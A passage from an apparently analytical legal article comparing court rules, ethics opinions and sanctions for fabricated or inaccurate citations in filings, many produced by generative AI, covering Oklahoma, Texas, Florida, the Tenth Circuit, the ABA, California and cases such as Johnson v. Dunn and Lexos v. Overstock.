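Oklahoma's rule covers more of a document than the other two in one respect, because it applies even to passages that cite no law. If a lawyer has a chatbot shorten two paragraphs about what a witness said, someone must check those paragraphs. The rule would also have covered the lawyer in *Mattox*, who said that ChatGPT had altered his citations while improving his style. But the rule defines generative AI as any AI that "generates content or data in response to a prompt or query", and a lawyer could reasonably wonder whether that includes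 the search box of a legal database.

All five Oklahoma judges signed the order. Presiding Judge Gary Lumpkin added that lawyers who sign a document already certify that every citation and quotation is accurate, and that they face sanctions and discipline if any is not. On his view, the new rule adds nothing to lawyers' existing duty to get citations right. The rule is arguably more lenient than the duty he describes, because it lets anyone responsible for the document do the checking, while he holds the signer answerable for the result. His remark concerns only lawyers, so the rule may still be useful to a prisoner who drafts her own appeal.

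The Texas court took a position close to Lumpkin's but put it into a rule for everyone. In its comment on the proposal, the court wrote that it had adopted the accuracy clause mainly because of AI, and that checking a filing matters "regardless of whether artificial intelligence was used". It proposed the same duty for appeals, where the signer would also vouch for citations to the trial record.

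### What each wording covers

The wording of a rule affects how it applies to the false *Cooter* quotation in the five imagined briefs. *Cooter* is a real case. If a brief gives the right volume and page but puts invented words in quotation marks, most lawyers would say its author has not "accurately cited" the case, but a defender could argue that Florida's clause covers only the reference. The Texas proposal removes that doubt by naming quotations.

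The word "fabricated" suggests that somebody or something made the words up. That fits the chatbot's sentence and the liar's, but it fits less well if a colleague wrote an honest paraphrase and someone added quotation marks by mistake. A Texas judge could deal with that mistake through the broader statement that the signer "verified its accuracy", which covers the quotation in all five briefs.

A lawyer who types volume 952 instead of 925 has cited her authority inaccurately without fabricating anything. The Sixth Circuit left such typing errors out of its count in *Whiting*. But Florida's text has no exception for them, although a judge may choose not to impose a sanction.

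Misdescribed holdings are the hardest to define, since lawyers legitimately argue over what a case decided. The Texas court wrote that it did not intend the rule to govern disputes about how to interpret or apply existing authorities, or how persuasive they are. A judge would still have to decide when an ambitious reading becomes an invented holding.

The Texas wording may also go further than the court intended. The signer must verify the accuracy of "the filing", and a filing contains facts as well as law. If a client gives her lawyer the wrong date for an accident, the lawyer can ask for documents but may have no way to check the date. The next clause avoids this problem because it requires only a reasonable inquiry and an honest belief that the filing has a basis. The court could prevent a conflict between the clauses by limiting the first one to legal authorities and citations to the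 record.

### A stricter standard for human errors

In Florida, a signer represents that there are good grounds for the document "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The Texas proposal has a similar qualifier in its clause about groundless filings. Neither court included the qualifier in its clause about accuracy. Read literally, the Florida rule means that a lawyer makes a false representation whenever a case she cites does not exist, even if she checked carefully and honestly believed it did. This is an interpretation of the text, and neither court has said it wants to hold lawyers liable without fault.

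The omission could be deliberate. Judges often assume that drafters who include a phrase in one clause and leave it out of the next did so for a reason. Two other Florida clauses also lack the phrase, but they concern things the signer knows about her own actions, namely whether she has read the document and whether she filed it to cause delay. She can be wrong about whether a case exists.

The Texas clause is more forgiving on one reading, because it describes what the signer did. If she opened all 30 decisions and misread one, she can say she reviewed and verified the filing. But "verify" can also mean to establish that something is true, and in that sense she failed to verify the filing.

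A strict reading would make little difference to a lawyer who looks up every case, since she would almost never file an invented one, but it would matter more to a partner who signs an associate's brief. Under a knowledge standard, the partner can defend herself by showing that she had good reason to trust the associate, whereas under a strict reading of Florida's clause, her representation would be false anyway and her trust could affect only the sanction. The same would be true of a lawyer who copies a faulty reference from a printed treatise. If courts adopt this reading, concern about chatbots will have led to stricter rules even for lawyers who never use them.

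A court can treat AI and human errors alike by making the rule for both stricter, as Florida did. Supporters of the AI-neutral view usually present it as a reason to leave the rules unchanged.

The Texas proposal would change the treatment of human errors in other ways too. The existing Rule 13 penalises a groundless filing only if the signer also acted in bad faith or meant to harass someone. The proposal would allow sanctions for groundlessness alone. It would also drop an old threat of contempt against anyone who brings a "fictitious suit as an experiment" to obtain a judge's opinion. In other respects the proposal is milder. A judge "may" impose sanctions, where the existing rule uses "shall", and must try a lesser sanction or explain why it would not be enough before holding a signer in contempt, striking a filing or dismissing a case.

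### Human verification in the Tenth Circuit

Other courts still prefer rules that mention AI specifically. In June 2026, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, Connecticut's judges required lawyers and self-represented litigants to independently check all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces. Anyone who ignores the requirement could lose their case.

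In November the Tenth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from Oklahoma and five other states, announced a rule that takes effect at the start of 2027. Lawyers and self-represented litigants must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, according to *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026). If they violate the rule, the court may refuse to consider the affected issue, strike the document, decide or dismiss the appeal, or impose financial sanctions. Henderson describes this as a rule for filings that use AI, but its scope is unclear because a certificate about "all" authorities could equally apply to a brief written without AI.

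The word "human" would have ruled out Rajan's argument in *Bunce*. Florida's clause lets a lawyer choose how to check, including with software, but holds her responsible if the software misses a fake. That seems better for a rule meant to last, because checking software is likely to improve, and requiring human checks would then make lawyers repeat work that a program already does well.

Henderson also reports that Charlotin sees a worldwide decrease in hallucination cases this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models. This is hard to reconcile with Charlotin's own list, in which more than half of the cases date from 2026. The number may have begun to fall late in the year, before most of these rules could have had much effect.

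### A national version of Florida's clause

On May 29, the day after Florida's decision, a federal magistrate judge in Jacksonville asked the committee that drafts the federal civil rules to consider something similar. Her *Rules Suggestion 26-CV-21* (Barksdale, 2026) proposed adding a fifth certification to Rule 11, that "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited." She hoped to prevent more standing orders by judges who see a gap in the rule, and cited one in her own district. That order requires every filer to certify either that nobody used generative AI or that someone carefully reviewed its output, according to The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* (2026).

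Barksdale's sentence is almost the same as Florida's, but its position changes its meaning. Rule 11's opening words about the signer's knowledge and reasonable inquiry would qualify it, as they do the other four certifications. A federal signer who had made that inquiry and honestly believed a non-existent case was real would therefore not violate the new clause. Barksdale's email, for example, refers to Rule 11(a), although the certifications it quotes are in Rule 11(b). That slip would literally be an inaccurate citation in a Florida brief, but her proposal would protect an honest signer who had checked with reasonable care.

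Courts already apply Rule 11 to invented cases, but the rule's text concerns whether existing law supports the legal contention, and a lawyer can cite an invented case for a correct statement of law. A lawyer in the position of Jae Lee in *Park* could argue that existing law supports her contention even though the case she cited is fake. Barksdale's new clause would rule out that argument, and it would cover false quotations from real cases more clearly than the current text. It would not change the 21-day period for withdrawing a paper, or settle how much fault a judge must find before imposing sanctions on the court's own initiative.

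The committee was expected to consider the proposal at its October meeting, which Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Advisory Committee on Civil Rules meeting* lists as October 21, 2026. It is unclear what the committee decided. A favourable decision would have been only the first step, since changes to the federal rules take years.

### The American Bar Association's opinion

Besides the courts' rules for filings, lawyers must follow professional rules that cover their dealings with clients and colleagues. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes model rules that most states follow closely. In July 2024 its ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI, an advisory opinion that applies the existing model rules to six areas of a lawyer's work.

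To meet the duty of competence, a lawyer needs a reasonable and current understanding of what her particular tool can and cannot do, but she does not have to become an expert in AI. How much checking she must do depends on the tool and the task. The committee gave the example of a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts. If she has checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found them accurate, she may not have to read every remaining contract herself.

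That approach suits contracts better than citations. If a lawyer checks *n* randomly chosen summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95 percent confident that the tool's error rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Even if 60 summaries are checked and have no errors, the error rate could still be close to 5 percent, or up to about 50 bad summaries among 1,000 contracts. A client might accept that in a preliminary review, but a court will not accept one invented case in a brief. If the brief has 30 citations and a lawyer checks ten at random, the lawyer would miss the invented case two times out of three.

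The committee said a lawyer needs a client's informed consent before putting the client's information into a tool that learns from what users enter, because the tool might later reproduce that information for someone else. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Although the duty of confidentiality is old, this step is new for most lawyers, who rarely ask for such consent before sending an email.

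A lawyer's duty to keep clients informed requires her to tell a client about her use of AI if the client asks. She must raise the subject herself if the output will influence an important decision, such as whether to settle based on a program's estimate of the chances at trial. She does not have to mention every use. The objections to telling a judge about AI largely do not apply here, because the client is paying for the work and has to make the decision.

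To meet the duty of candor, the lawyer must review the AI's analysis and citations before filing and correct any errors, including the omission of a controlling decision. The duty to correct omissions goes further than the federal and Florida certifications, which concern what is in the brief and do not expressly cover a case the AI left out.

Managers must set clear policies on AI and make sure that lawyers and staff are trained, which extends their existing duty to supervise. A lawyer who bills by the hour and spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool may charge for that time and for reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the tool saved. She normally may not bill a client for learning to use a tool that she will use for everyone, just as she couldn't for a new spreadsheet program.

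### California's proposed comments

In August 2025 the California Supreme Court directed the State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, to consider adding its existing advice on AI to the official comments on the professional rules. The State Bar's ethics committee released a first draft in March 2026 and a revised draft in June. ABA Journal's *State Bar of California proposes first AI-specific changes to ethics rules* quotes the first draft, and the State Bar of California's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the revised one.

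| Rule | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Competence | Independently review and verify "any output" used in representing a client | Exercise professional judgment about all aspects of the use; verify authorities cited to clients and other parties |
| 1.4 Communication | Inform the client if the technology poses a significant risk or materially affects the work | Consider what the client needs to know, given the facts of the case |
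| 1.6 Confidentiality | "Reveal" includes AI use | "Reveal" includes exposing information to a system if that creates a substantial risk of improper use |
| 3.3 Candor | Verify that cited authorities exist and are accurate | No change |
| 5.1 Managers | Make reasonable efforts to set internal policies on AI | No change |
| 5.3 Assistants | Instruct and supervise staff in their use of technology | No change |

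The second comment period closed on August 6, 2026. The State Bar's board would then have to consider the text, and the California Supreme Court would have to adopt it. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) point out in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that the proposals change only the comments to the rules. Under California's Rule 1.0, comments help lawyers interpret the rules but are not themselves a basis for discipline.

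California's Rule 3.3, on candor, forbids only knowing falsehoods, as New York's does. The proposed comment to that rule, one of six, adds that the duty of candor includes an obligation to verify that no authority is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context". The committee calls its amendments clarifying, but this comment describes a duty of care that the rule does not contain. Because a comment cannot support discipline, the State Bar probably could not enforce that duty through Rule 3.3 alone. A duty to check fits more naturally under competence. The comment does treat all errors alike, because it covers every cited authority and mentions AI only as one possible source.

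The comments on managers and assistants clarify old duties: a firm that already had to supervise its staff now knows that this duty covers the chatbots they use. The confidentiality comment is more of an interpretation, because typing a client's secret into a program does not obviously "reveal" it to anyone. Under the revised text, the answer depends on details such as whether the provider keeps the data or trains models on it.

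In *Comment to the California State Bar on AI-related proposed ethics rule changes*, Riana Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, considers the proposals a good start. But she argues that the duties of competence and candor should also address lawyers who unwittingly offer deepfakes as evidence or fail to challenge deepfakes offered by the other side. A lawyer can confirm in a minute that a case exists but may need an expert to examine a video, so a duty to verify evidence would have to be less absolute than the one for citations.

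### Verifying the work of an AI agent

Joe Stephens, who works for Steno, a company that sells services to law firms, objected to the March draft's requirement to verify "any output". He is concerned with agentic AI, systems that plan and carry out a series of steps with little human involvement. A lawyer might ask such a system to find the gaps in an opposing brief, research the counterarguments and draft a reply. In *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* (2026), Stephens argues that the draft leaves the lawyer with two bad options. She can check only the finished reply, and may miss mistakes in the earlier steps, or she can retrace every step, in which case the tool saves her no work.

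The committee had already removed the phrase "any output" when his column appeared in July, but the problem he describes does not depend on that phrase. Suppose the agent finds 60 cases, discards 45 and cites 15. The lawyer reads all 15 and confirms that they are real and that the draft describes them accurately. She still does not know whether one of the discarded cases is a binding decision against her client. Stephens suggests an exception under which thoroughly checking the final product would be enough, but that check would not reveal the missing case.

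But she does not have to review all 45 discarded cases either. She can run her own search for adverse decisions. A sensible partner does the same with an associate's memo, and nobody expects the partner to repeat every search. The duty to exercise professional judgment allows this kind of independent test, which is one reason the June wording improves on the March draft.

Stephens also complains that the draft never mentions agentic AI, although the court had asked about it. The court's letter told the State Bar to consider adding guidance on the subject to the comments, which Stephens overstates as an instruction to write formal rules. The committee instead covered agentic AI in its updated *Practical Guidance*, which the State Bar's board approved in May. According to Mohebbi and Brewer's summary, lawyers must oversee a system more closely the more autonomous it is, and a lawyer must review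 and approve every document before it goes to a court. The guidance also treats supervising software as part of the lawyer's own competence, which partly answers Stephens's question about who counts as the supervisor of a program that runs overnight.

The ban on unreviewed filing is an old duty, since a lawyer could never let an unsupervised assistant file papers in her name. The duty to reassess a tool from time to time, even one she has used without trouble, is newer. It arises because developers update their models, whereas a printed law report never changed after she bought it. Stephens has a fair point about where the committee put this guidance, because the court had wanted the comments to make it better known, and lawyers who read only the rules and comments will not find it.

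### Checking the other side's citations

All these duties concern a lawyer's own work, but judges have also begun to criticise lawyers who failed to notice fake cases in an opponent's brief. In September 2025, a California appeals court imposed a $10,000 sanction on the plaintiff's lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* for fabricated citations and quotations. The court found the appeal frivolous but refused to award the other side its legal fees. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps* reports that the opposing lawyers had not told the court about the fakes and seem to have learned of them only from its show-cause order.

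Two months later, in *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minneapolis trial court found it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations. It held that lawyers must respond to each other's arguments, "including completing a basic cite-check", but did not sanction the lawyer because he had not cited any fake cases himself.

Appeals courts have asked similar questions at oral argument. UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* describes *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*, in which about half the cases cited in a brief did not exist or were wrongly labelled as decisions of the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Chicago. The judges asked the government's lawyer whether the government should have noticed, and in June 2026 they fined the lawyer responsible for the brief $5,000. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, judges questioned lawyers for both defendants. The city's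 lawyer said she had read the plaintiff's brief but focused on the part that concerned the city. One judge told the lawyers that it was "your responsibility also to alert the court".

It is too early to call this a general duty. The UIC librarians note that lawyers must report serious misconduct they know about but have no duty to investigate every opposing filing. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the ABA's ethics committee, calls it a "slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. So far the courts in these examples have mostly stopped short of sanctions and have instead criticized the lawyers or denied them fees.

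There is a good argument for the judges' expectation. If a lawyer has to report only the invented cases she knows about, she is safer not looking for them. The risk of being refused fees gives her a reason to look. She also has to read the main cases cited against her client to answer them, and she should notice an invented one when she tries to open it.

But the expectation shifts work from the person who caused the problem to the people it harms. It can also duplicate that work. If a full check of a brief costs $750, as in the earlier invented example, four defendants who each check the plaintiff's citations spend $3,000 in total. A court could reduce the unfairness by ordering the offender to pay for the check whenever the check uncovers a fake citation.

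The expectation applies whether or not AI was used, since a basic cite-check would find a case invented by a person just as easily. According to Wilkinson, lawyers in the past might have looked up an opponent's citations only if something seemed wrong. AI has therefore raised what judges expect even in cases where nobody used it, and Florida's clause may have the same effect.

A California dispute over a dog produced the harshest result so far. Joan Pablo Torres Campos sued his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz, for shared custody of it. Munoz's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. Torres Campos's lawyer replied without noticing, then drafted a proposed order that cited both cases as real, and the trial judge adopted it. In March 2026 an appeals court agreed that the judge had been wrong to rely on the cases, but held that Torres Campos had forfeited the point because of his lawyer's actions.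 The decision shows that a client can lose an argument because his lawyer trusted the other side's research. It does not show that lawyers must check their opponents' citations, since his lawyer had broken an ordinary duty by putting unchecked cases in her own document.

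## Are the penalties the same in practice?

Florida's clause and Rule 11 both cover every false citation, but the judge chooses the sanction and could impose a heavier one because the error came from a chatbot. Finding out whether judges do this would require comparing the AI cases with similar human errors, which hardly anyone has collected, and Charlotin's database covers only AI cases.

### A thin baseline

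Liu and colleagues write that invented citations "existed but were rare" before chatbots. The known sanctions from that period are mostly at the extremes. The English barrister who went to prison over a fake authority had acted deliberately. Lawyers who distorted real cases received much lighter penalties. In *Precision Specialty Metals v. United States* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld a formal reprimand of a Justice Department lawyer who had cut inconvenient words from her quotations, but she was not fined. Most misquotations probably led to nothing worse than a correction in the other side's brief, which no database would record.

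None of these people is a good match for a lawyer who carelessly cites a nonexistent case, because that was very hard to do by accident before 2023. *Whiting* is a more recent comparison. The Sixth Circuit fined two lawyers $15,000 each without finding that they had used AI, but much of that penalty was for defying the court.

Orders that sanction a whole legal team are more useful. A lawyer who signs a colleague's brief without checking it makes a human error, even if the colleague used a chatbot. A judge who sanctions both lawyers has to decide how their mistakes compare.

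### Five lawyers in Kansas

In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc.* (2026), a patent case about changing the image of a cursor on a website, Judge Julie Robinson of the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas listed eleven problems with the authorities in one of Lexos's briefs. Three of them recurred in a second brief. One invented case, *Hockett v. City of Topeka*, had the docket number of a Social Security appeal that Robinson had handled.

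Sandeep Seth, who wrote most of the brief, asked ChatGPT to act as a judge and supply legal authority against Overstock's motion. He did not check the results or tell his colleagues where they came from. Judge Robinson publicly admonished all five lawyers and fined four of them a total of $12,000.

| Lawyer | Part in the error | Response | Further sanction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth | Used ChatGPT and did not check its output | Apologised and took all the blame, but stressed that about 95 percent of the brief was human work | $5,000, removal from the case, and a report to his disciplinary authorities |
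| Kenneth Kula | Had his name on briefs he had not read | Did not accept responsibility | $3,000 |
| Christopher Joe, lead lawyer | Had his name on briefs he had not read | Did not accept responsibility | $3,000 |
| David Cooper, local counsel | Read the briefs but did not check the citations | Accepted his duty and gave up sponsoring outside lawyers for a year | $1,000 |
| Michael Doell, the most junior | Helped to draft and edit | Not a factor in the sanction | None |

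Kula, Joe and Cooper had not used AI, yet they paid $7,000 of the $12,000. Kula and Joe each paid three times as much as Cooper because they had read nothing and showed no remorse. Robinson mostly compared degrees of carelessness and candor, and she could have done the same if Seth had made up the cases himself.

She did treat one factor related to the tool as an aggravating circumstance: Seth had used ChatGPT for the first time without understanding it. A beginner's ignorance makes it harder to show that he knowingly took a risk, but here it increased the penalty. These effects are consistent if the fault is taking on a task with an unfamiliar tool, much as a lawyer may be at fault for taking a case in an unfamiliar field.

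When Robinson sanctioned the whole group, she also took account of the number of recent AI cases and the publicity around them. Kula might have paid less for signing an unread brief in 2019, when a colleague's draft was unlikely to contain invented cases. The publicity is a fair reason to expect more checking, but it means AI can increase the penalty for a human mistake.

### Disqualification in Alabama

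The same is true of *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), in which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Alabama removed three lawyers from a case over five false citations. They were defending a former head of Alabama's prisons against a lawsuit by a prisoner, Frankie Johnson. William Cranford drafted two routine motions. Matthew Reeves, a partner, added citations from ChatGPT without checking them. Cranford checked the additions for grammar and typos, then signed and filed the motions. William Lunsford, who led their practice group, let his name go on both.

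Judge Anna Manasco reprimanded and disqualified Reeves, Cranford and Lunsford and referred them to the bodies that license them. She also made them send her order to their clients, their opponents and the judge in every pending case, and to every lawyer in their firm. Only Reeves had known that ChatGPT was used. Manasco found that he had been extremely reckless, and that the other two had been so indifferent to the truth that their conduct, like his, was equivalent to bad faith.

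She wrote that sham citations reflect an extreme failure of duty "whether generated by artificial or human intelligence". But her reasons for going beyond a fine were largely about AI. She called "this kind of AI misuse" an urgent problem that would keep adding costs for courts and litigants unless someone stopped it soon. So Cranford and Lunsford, who had not used AI, received a penalty designed to deter its misuse.

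Manasco relied in part on a sanctions order from earlier in 2025 that did not involve AI. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge sanctions 3 LGBTQ rights lawyers*, Judge Liles Burke reprimanded three lawyers, and disqualified two of them, for dropping two lawsuits in the hope of getting a more sympathetic judge. Alabama's federal judges therefore do not reserve disqualification for AI cases. However, Burke was punishing a deliberate manoeuvre, while Cranford and Lunsford had failed to check a partner's edits. Two orders by two judges can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that judges can punish carelessness over AI citations about as severely as some deliberate misconduct.

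### The price of denial and repetition

Manasco's survey of AI cases up to mid-2025 suggests that lawyers did not save much money by admitting a mistake at once. In two cases where lawyers first defended fake citations as real, one of them *Mata*, judges imposed penalties of between $1,500 and $5,000. Where lawyers promptly accepted responsibility, the fines she listed ran from $500 to $3,000, apart from an award of $31,100 in fees and costs against two firms.

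The gap has since widened, mainly because judges now add sanctions other than fines. The next table covers two Oregon cases from the Washington State Bar Association's *Parade of Horribles*, a New York appeal from Rovini's *Avoiding Sanctions in the Gen AI Era* (2026), and *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, the trademark case in which Steven Feldman kept filing false citations.

| Case | False authority | Conduct afterwards | Outcome |
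|---|---|---|---|
| *Green Building Initiative* | 2 invented cases | The firm promptly admitted the problem and took remedial steps | Court satisfied |
| *LeTennier* | At least 23 invented cases | The defence blamed formatting, then cited more fakes | $7,500 from the lawyer, $2,500 from the client |
| *Couvrette* | 15 invented cases and 8 invented quotations | No explanation and no remorse | $15,500 fine, other side's fees, claims dismissed |
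| *Flycatcher* | False citations in three filings | More false citations after a show-cause order | Default judgment and other side's fees |

In *LeTennier*, the judges set separate amounts for separate wrongs, which few courts do. They fined the lawyer $5,000 for the fabricated cases, and fined him and his client $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal. An appeal written without AI could have drawn the same $2,500 fines. The $5,000 fine is harder to interpret because it also reflects repetition, since more than half of the invented cases came after the other side had raised the problem.

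The fine in *Couvrette* came from a formula that an Oregon appeals court had recently developed. The total matches $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation. At those rates, the lawyers in *Johnson* would have owed about $2,500, and Heather Hersh would have owed $16,000 for her 16 false quotations instead of $2,500. A fixed fine per citation would treat human and AI errors alike, but it ignores fault. The *Couvrette* court addressed the rest of the conduct separately by dismissing the claims, because one of the clients appeared to have helped generate the fakes.

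The default judgment in *Flycatcher* had more to do with Feldman's later conduct than with his original error. National Law Review's *Court Sanctions Highlight Potential Risks of Using Unchecked AI in Litigation* (2026) describes how he answered a show-cause order with a florid document that invoked *Fahrenheit 451* and the ancient libraries of Ashurbanipal. The document also contained a false citation, and Failla thought that generative AI had written it. A few days before the hearing, Feldman submitted another brief with false citations. Failla wrote that Feldman gave many answers at the hearing, "only a few of which were true", in a passage quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer's Repeated Filings with AI Hallucinations Lead to Default Judgment Against Client* (2026). A lawyer who kept inventing cases without AI after such an order would probably be treated no better.

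Feldman's client suffered the most. Rule 11 protects a client from a fine for her lawyer's bad legal argument, but a default judgment can cost her far more. As The Volokh Conspiracy notes, her likely remedy is to sue the lawyer for malpractice. A default judgment is hard to defend unless the client knew what was happening or no milder sanction would work. In *Johnson*, Manasco declined to sanction the client because the client had known nothing about the citations.

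Appeals courts have also become stricter with lawyers who deny using AI. The law firm Steptoe reports that in June 2026 the Ninth Circuit suspended two immigration lawyers in *LNU v. Blanche* after they passed off invented cases and quotations as typing errors. The judges wrote that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI". Lawyers therefore have a good reason to admit using it, but an admission may not end the matter. In a Delaware patent case, a lawyer himself told the court that AI had put errors into a joint brief. Judge Choe-Groves still ordered him to show cause and offered him a hearing in August 2026.

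### Deterrence and proportionality

Manasco gave the fullest argument for heavier penalties. She thought small fines did not reflect the danger fake citations pose to the courts and had clearly not worked. If fines and embarrassment were effective, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite". These penalties also mean little to a lawyer whose client keeps paying him, as the Alabama agency had continued to do.

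The number of cases is weak evidence of that, as is the growth of Charlotin's list, for the same reasons. Her point about paying clients is stronger, because a few thousand dollars is a minor expense for a partner with long-running state contracts, whereas disqualification takes the work away.

In *Reasonable or Overreach?* (2025), Ralph Artigliere, a retired Florida judge, and William Hamilton, who teaches law at the University of Florida, argue that the *Johnson* sanctions went too far. They point out that the reported cases are a tiny share of the millions of papers filed each year, and that other judges had recently punished similar conduct far less severely. In *In re Martin*, decided five days before *Johnson*, a bankruptcy judge fined a lawyer $5,500 and sent him and a senior partner on a training course. In the State Farm dispute, Michael Wilner ordered two law firms to pay about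 $31,000. He accepted the individual lawyers' apologies and neither sanctioned nor named them.

They propose that judges rate each case low, medium or high on four points:

- **Harm:** whether the error delayed the case, misled the court or spread to other documents.
- **Culpability:** what each lawyer knew, what her role required and what warnings she had received.
- **Remediation:** how quickly and fully she corrected the record, and whether she paid the other side's costs.
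- **Deterrence:** whether she had done it before, and whether a narrower sanction would work.

Low or medium ratings would lead to a correction, an award of fees or compulsory training. A judge would reserve removal from the case and referral to the bar for high ratings. On this view, the *Johnson* lawyers deserved lighter sanctions that varied between lawyers.

The test could apply to any false citation, since none of the four points depends on the use of AI. It also shows the weakest part of Manasco's order, which treated Reeves the same as two colleagues who did not know ChatGPT had been used. The test gives Reeves a weaker case for leniency, because Artigliere and Hamilton list ignoring a firm's policy as a sign of greater culpability, and Reeves admitted doing that. His firm, Butler Snow, had warned its lawyers in June 2023 that AI output could look perfectly researched and be wholly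 inaccurate.

The two sides disagree most sharply about whether luck should reduce the penalty. The *Johnson* motions stated the law correctly, and the lawyers later found real cases to support them. Artigliere and Hamilton treat this as a reason for leniency because the fake citations did little damage. Manasco called it "a stroke of pure luck" and refused to reduce the penalty for it, since doing so would tempt lawyers who already feel sure of the law to skip checking their citations.

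A lawyer who cites a case without opening it cannot know whether a fake one will turn out to be harmless, so the fine should reflect the risk she took. Compensation should cover only the other side's actual loss, so if they spent two hours exposing the fakes, the lawyer should pay for two hours.

Whether heavier penalties for AI errors are unequal treatment depends on how one reads Rule 11's limit on sanctions. A judge may impose no more than is enough to deter the offender and "others similarly situated". If thousands of lawyers can now make the same mistake with a few keystrokes, deterring them may take a larger fine than deterring the few who would invent a case themselves. On that reading, a neutral rule allows a heavier penalty for AI errors. But each offender's penalty then depends partly on how common the error is, which she did not cause.

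Some judges see no reason for the extra severity. Artigliere and Hamilton quote Xavier Rodriguez, the Texas judge who urged the Fifth Circuit to leave AI out of its certificate. He thinks many of his colleagues have overreacted, and that missing an AI model's mistake is "not wholly different" from missing a first-year lawyer's. Other judges have moved towards Manasco's approach. In August 2025 a magistrate judge in Arizona followed *Johnson* and removed a lawyer from a case over a brief that a contract attorney had drafted. In June 2026, according to Steptoe, Judge Sharion Aycock removed all four lawyers from a Mississippi case in which both sides had cited invented authorities, and barred two of them from her district for two years.

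### Local counsel, partners and associates

Many federal courts let an outside lawyer appear in a single case if a local lawyer sponsors her. The sponsor, known as local counsel, often signs and files papers that other people wrote. In one case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, the sponsor swore to remain responsible for an outside lawyer's filings and to keep signing them himself.

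Cooper, who was local counsel in the Kansas case, received the drafts on the day they were due and paid $1,000. In November 2026, a federal magistrate judge in Delaware found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules over AI-generated authorities in a brief. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports $3,000 sanctions on two of them and none on the third, who was local counsel. He said the brief had reached him at the last minute but took responsibility.

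The two local lawyers had similar excuses and attitudes, so the difference seems to come mostly from the judges. A local lawyer who gets a brief at the last minute has less chance to check it, which is a fair reason to sanction them less than the lawyer who wrote it. It is a weaker reason for no sanction at all, because the court requires a local signature so that someone it can hold accountable vouches for the brief.

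Courts have generally been more lenient with junior lawyers, for good reasons. A partner can order someone to check the citations, while an associate may not feel able to question a partner's work. Robinson imposed no further penalty on Doell because his supervisors had put him in a difficult position and had not told him to check Seth's authorities. Manasco released Daniel Chism, an associate who was named on one of the motions but had not worked on either.

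A sanction can also harm a lawyer more than the size of the fine suggests. T. Michael Morgan, of the large injury firm Morgan & Morgan, was one of the lawyers a Wyoming federal judge fined $1,000 in 2025 for letting a colleague cite AI-generated cases in a filing under their names. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) recounts that in May 2026 a Massachusetts judge refused to let him appear in a case there because of it. The judge wrote that Morgan had not shown he had learned from his mistakes.

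### Firms, litigants without lawyers, and judges

A large firm can reduce a sanction by paying for measures that a lawyer working alone cannot afford. After the *Johnson* errors were discovered, Butler Snow paid for an outside investigation, and a review of 2,400 citations in 330 filings found no other fakes. Manasco released the firm, partly because of this and partly because it had warned its lawyers in advance. Wilner did the reverse in the State Farm dispute, ordering the firms to pay but not penalizing the individual lawyers. Both judges were dealing with well-resourced teams who admitted their mistakes, and the lawyers' roles don't explain why the firms were penalized in California and the individuals in Alabama.

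A thorough review deserves some credit because it protects other clients and courts. But judges should measure it against what the lawyer could reasonably do. A solo lawyer who rechecks her last ten briefs may have made as serious an effort as a firm that hires investigators.

Sullivan & Cromwell, one of New York's best-known law firms, apologised to a bankruptcy judge in April 2026 for a filing with numerous AI errors, including invented cases. Calvert reports the apology but mentions no penalty. That alone does not show favouritism, since the much less prominent dispute in *Green Building* also ended without a sanction after a firm promptly owned up.

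People who represent themselves have no licence to lose, so a judge can't refer them to the bar or disqualify them, which leaves mostly warnings, fines and damage to their case. In May 2026, a New York appeals court decided that a father who had drafted his own brief with AI should pay a monetary sanction for citing non-existent authority, according to New York Appellate Digest's *Father, Pro Se, Drafted His Appellate Brief with GenAI* (2026). In the 2024 Missouri case *Kruse v. Karlen*, a man who was representing himself, though Rovini calls him an attorney, filed an appeal with 22 fabricated citations. He had to pay $10,000, four times Hersh's fine, although she was a lawyer who had misled the judges.

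Laypeople's role warrants a lighter penalty because they lack legal training and often lack access to legal databases. Liu and colleagues observe that courts' responses to hallucinations were not designed for laypeople. If people need a paid database to use AI safely, hiring a lawyer may be cheaper and less risky than representing themselves. A $1,000 fine is also a greater burden for someone who couldn't afford a lawyer than for a partner at a large firm. These reasons don't excuse a litigant who keeps filing fake citations after a warning.

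Judges have made AI-assisted errors too. In July 2025 two federal judges, Julien Neals in New Jersey and Henry Wingate in Mississippi, withdrew rulings after lawyers questioned their accuracy. Months later, when a senator asked, both said members of their staff had used AI. Neither paid a fine. Artigliere and Hamilton note that such errors are generally not treated as bad faith, even though judges are fully responsible for what they sign.

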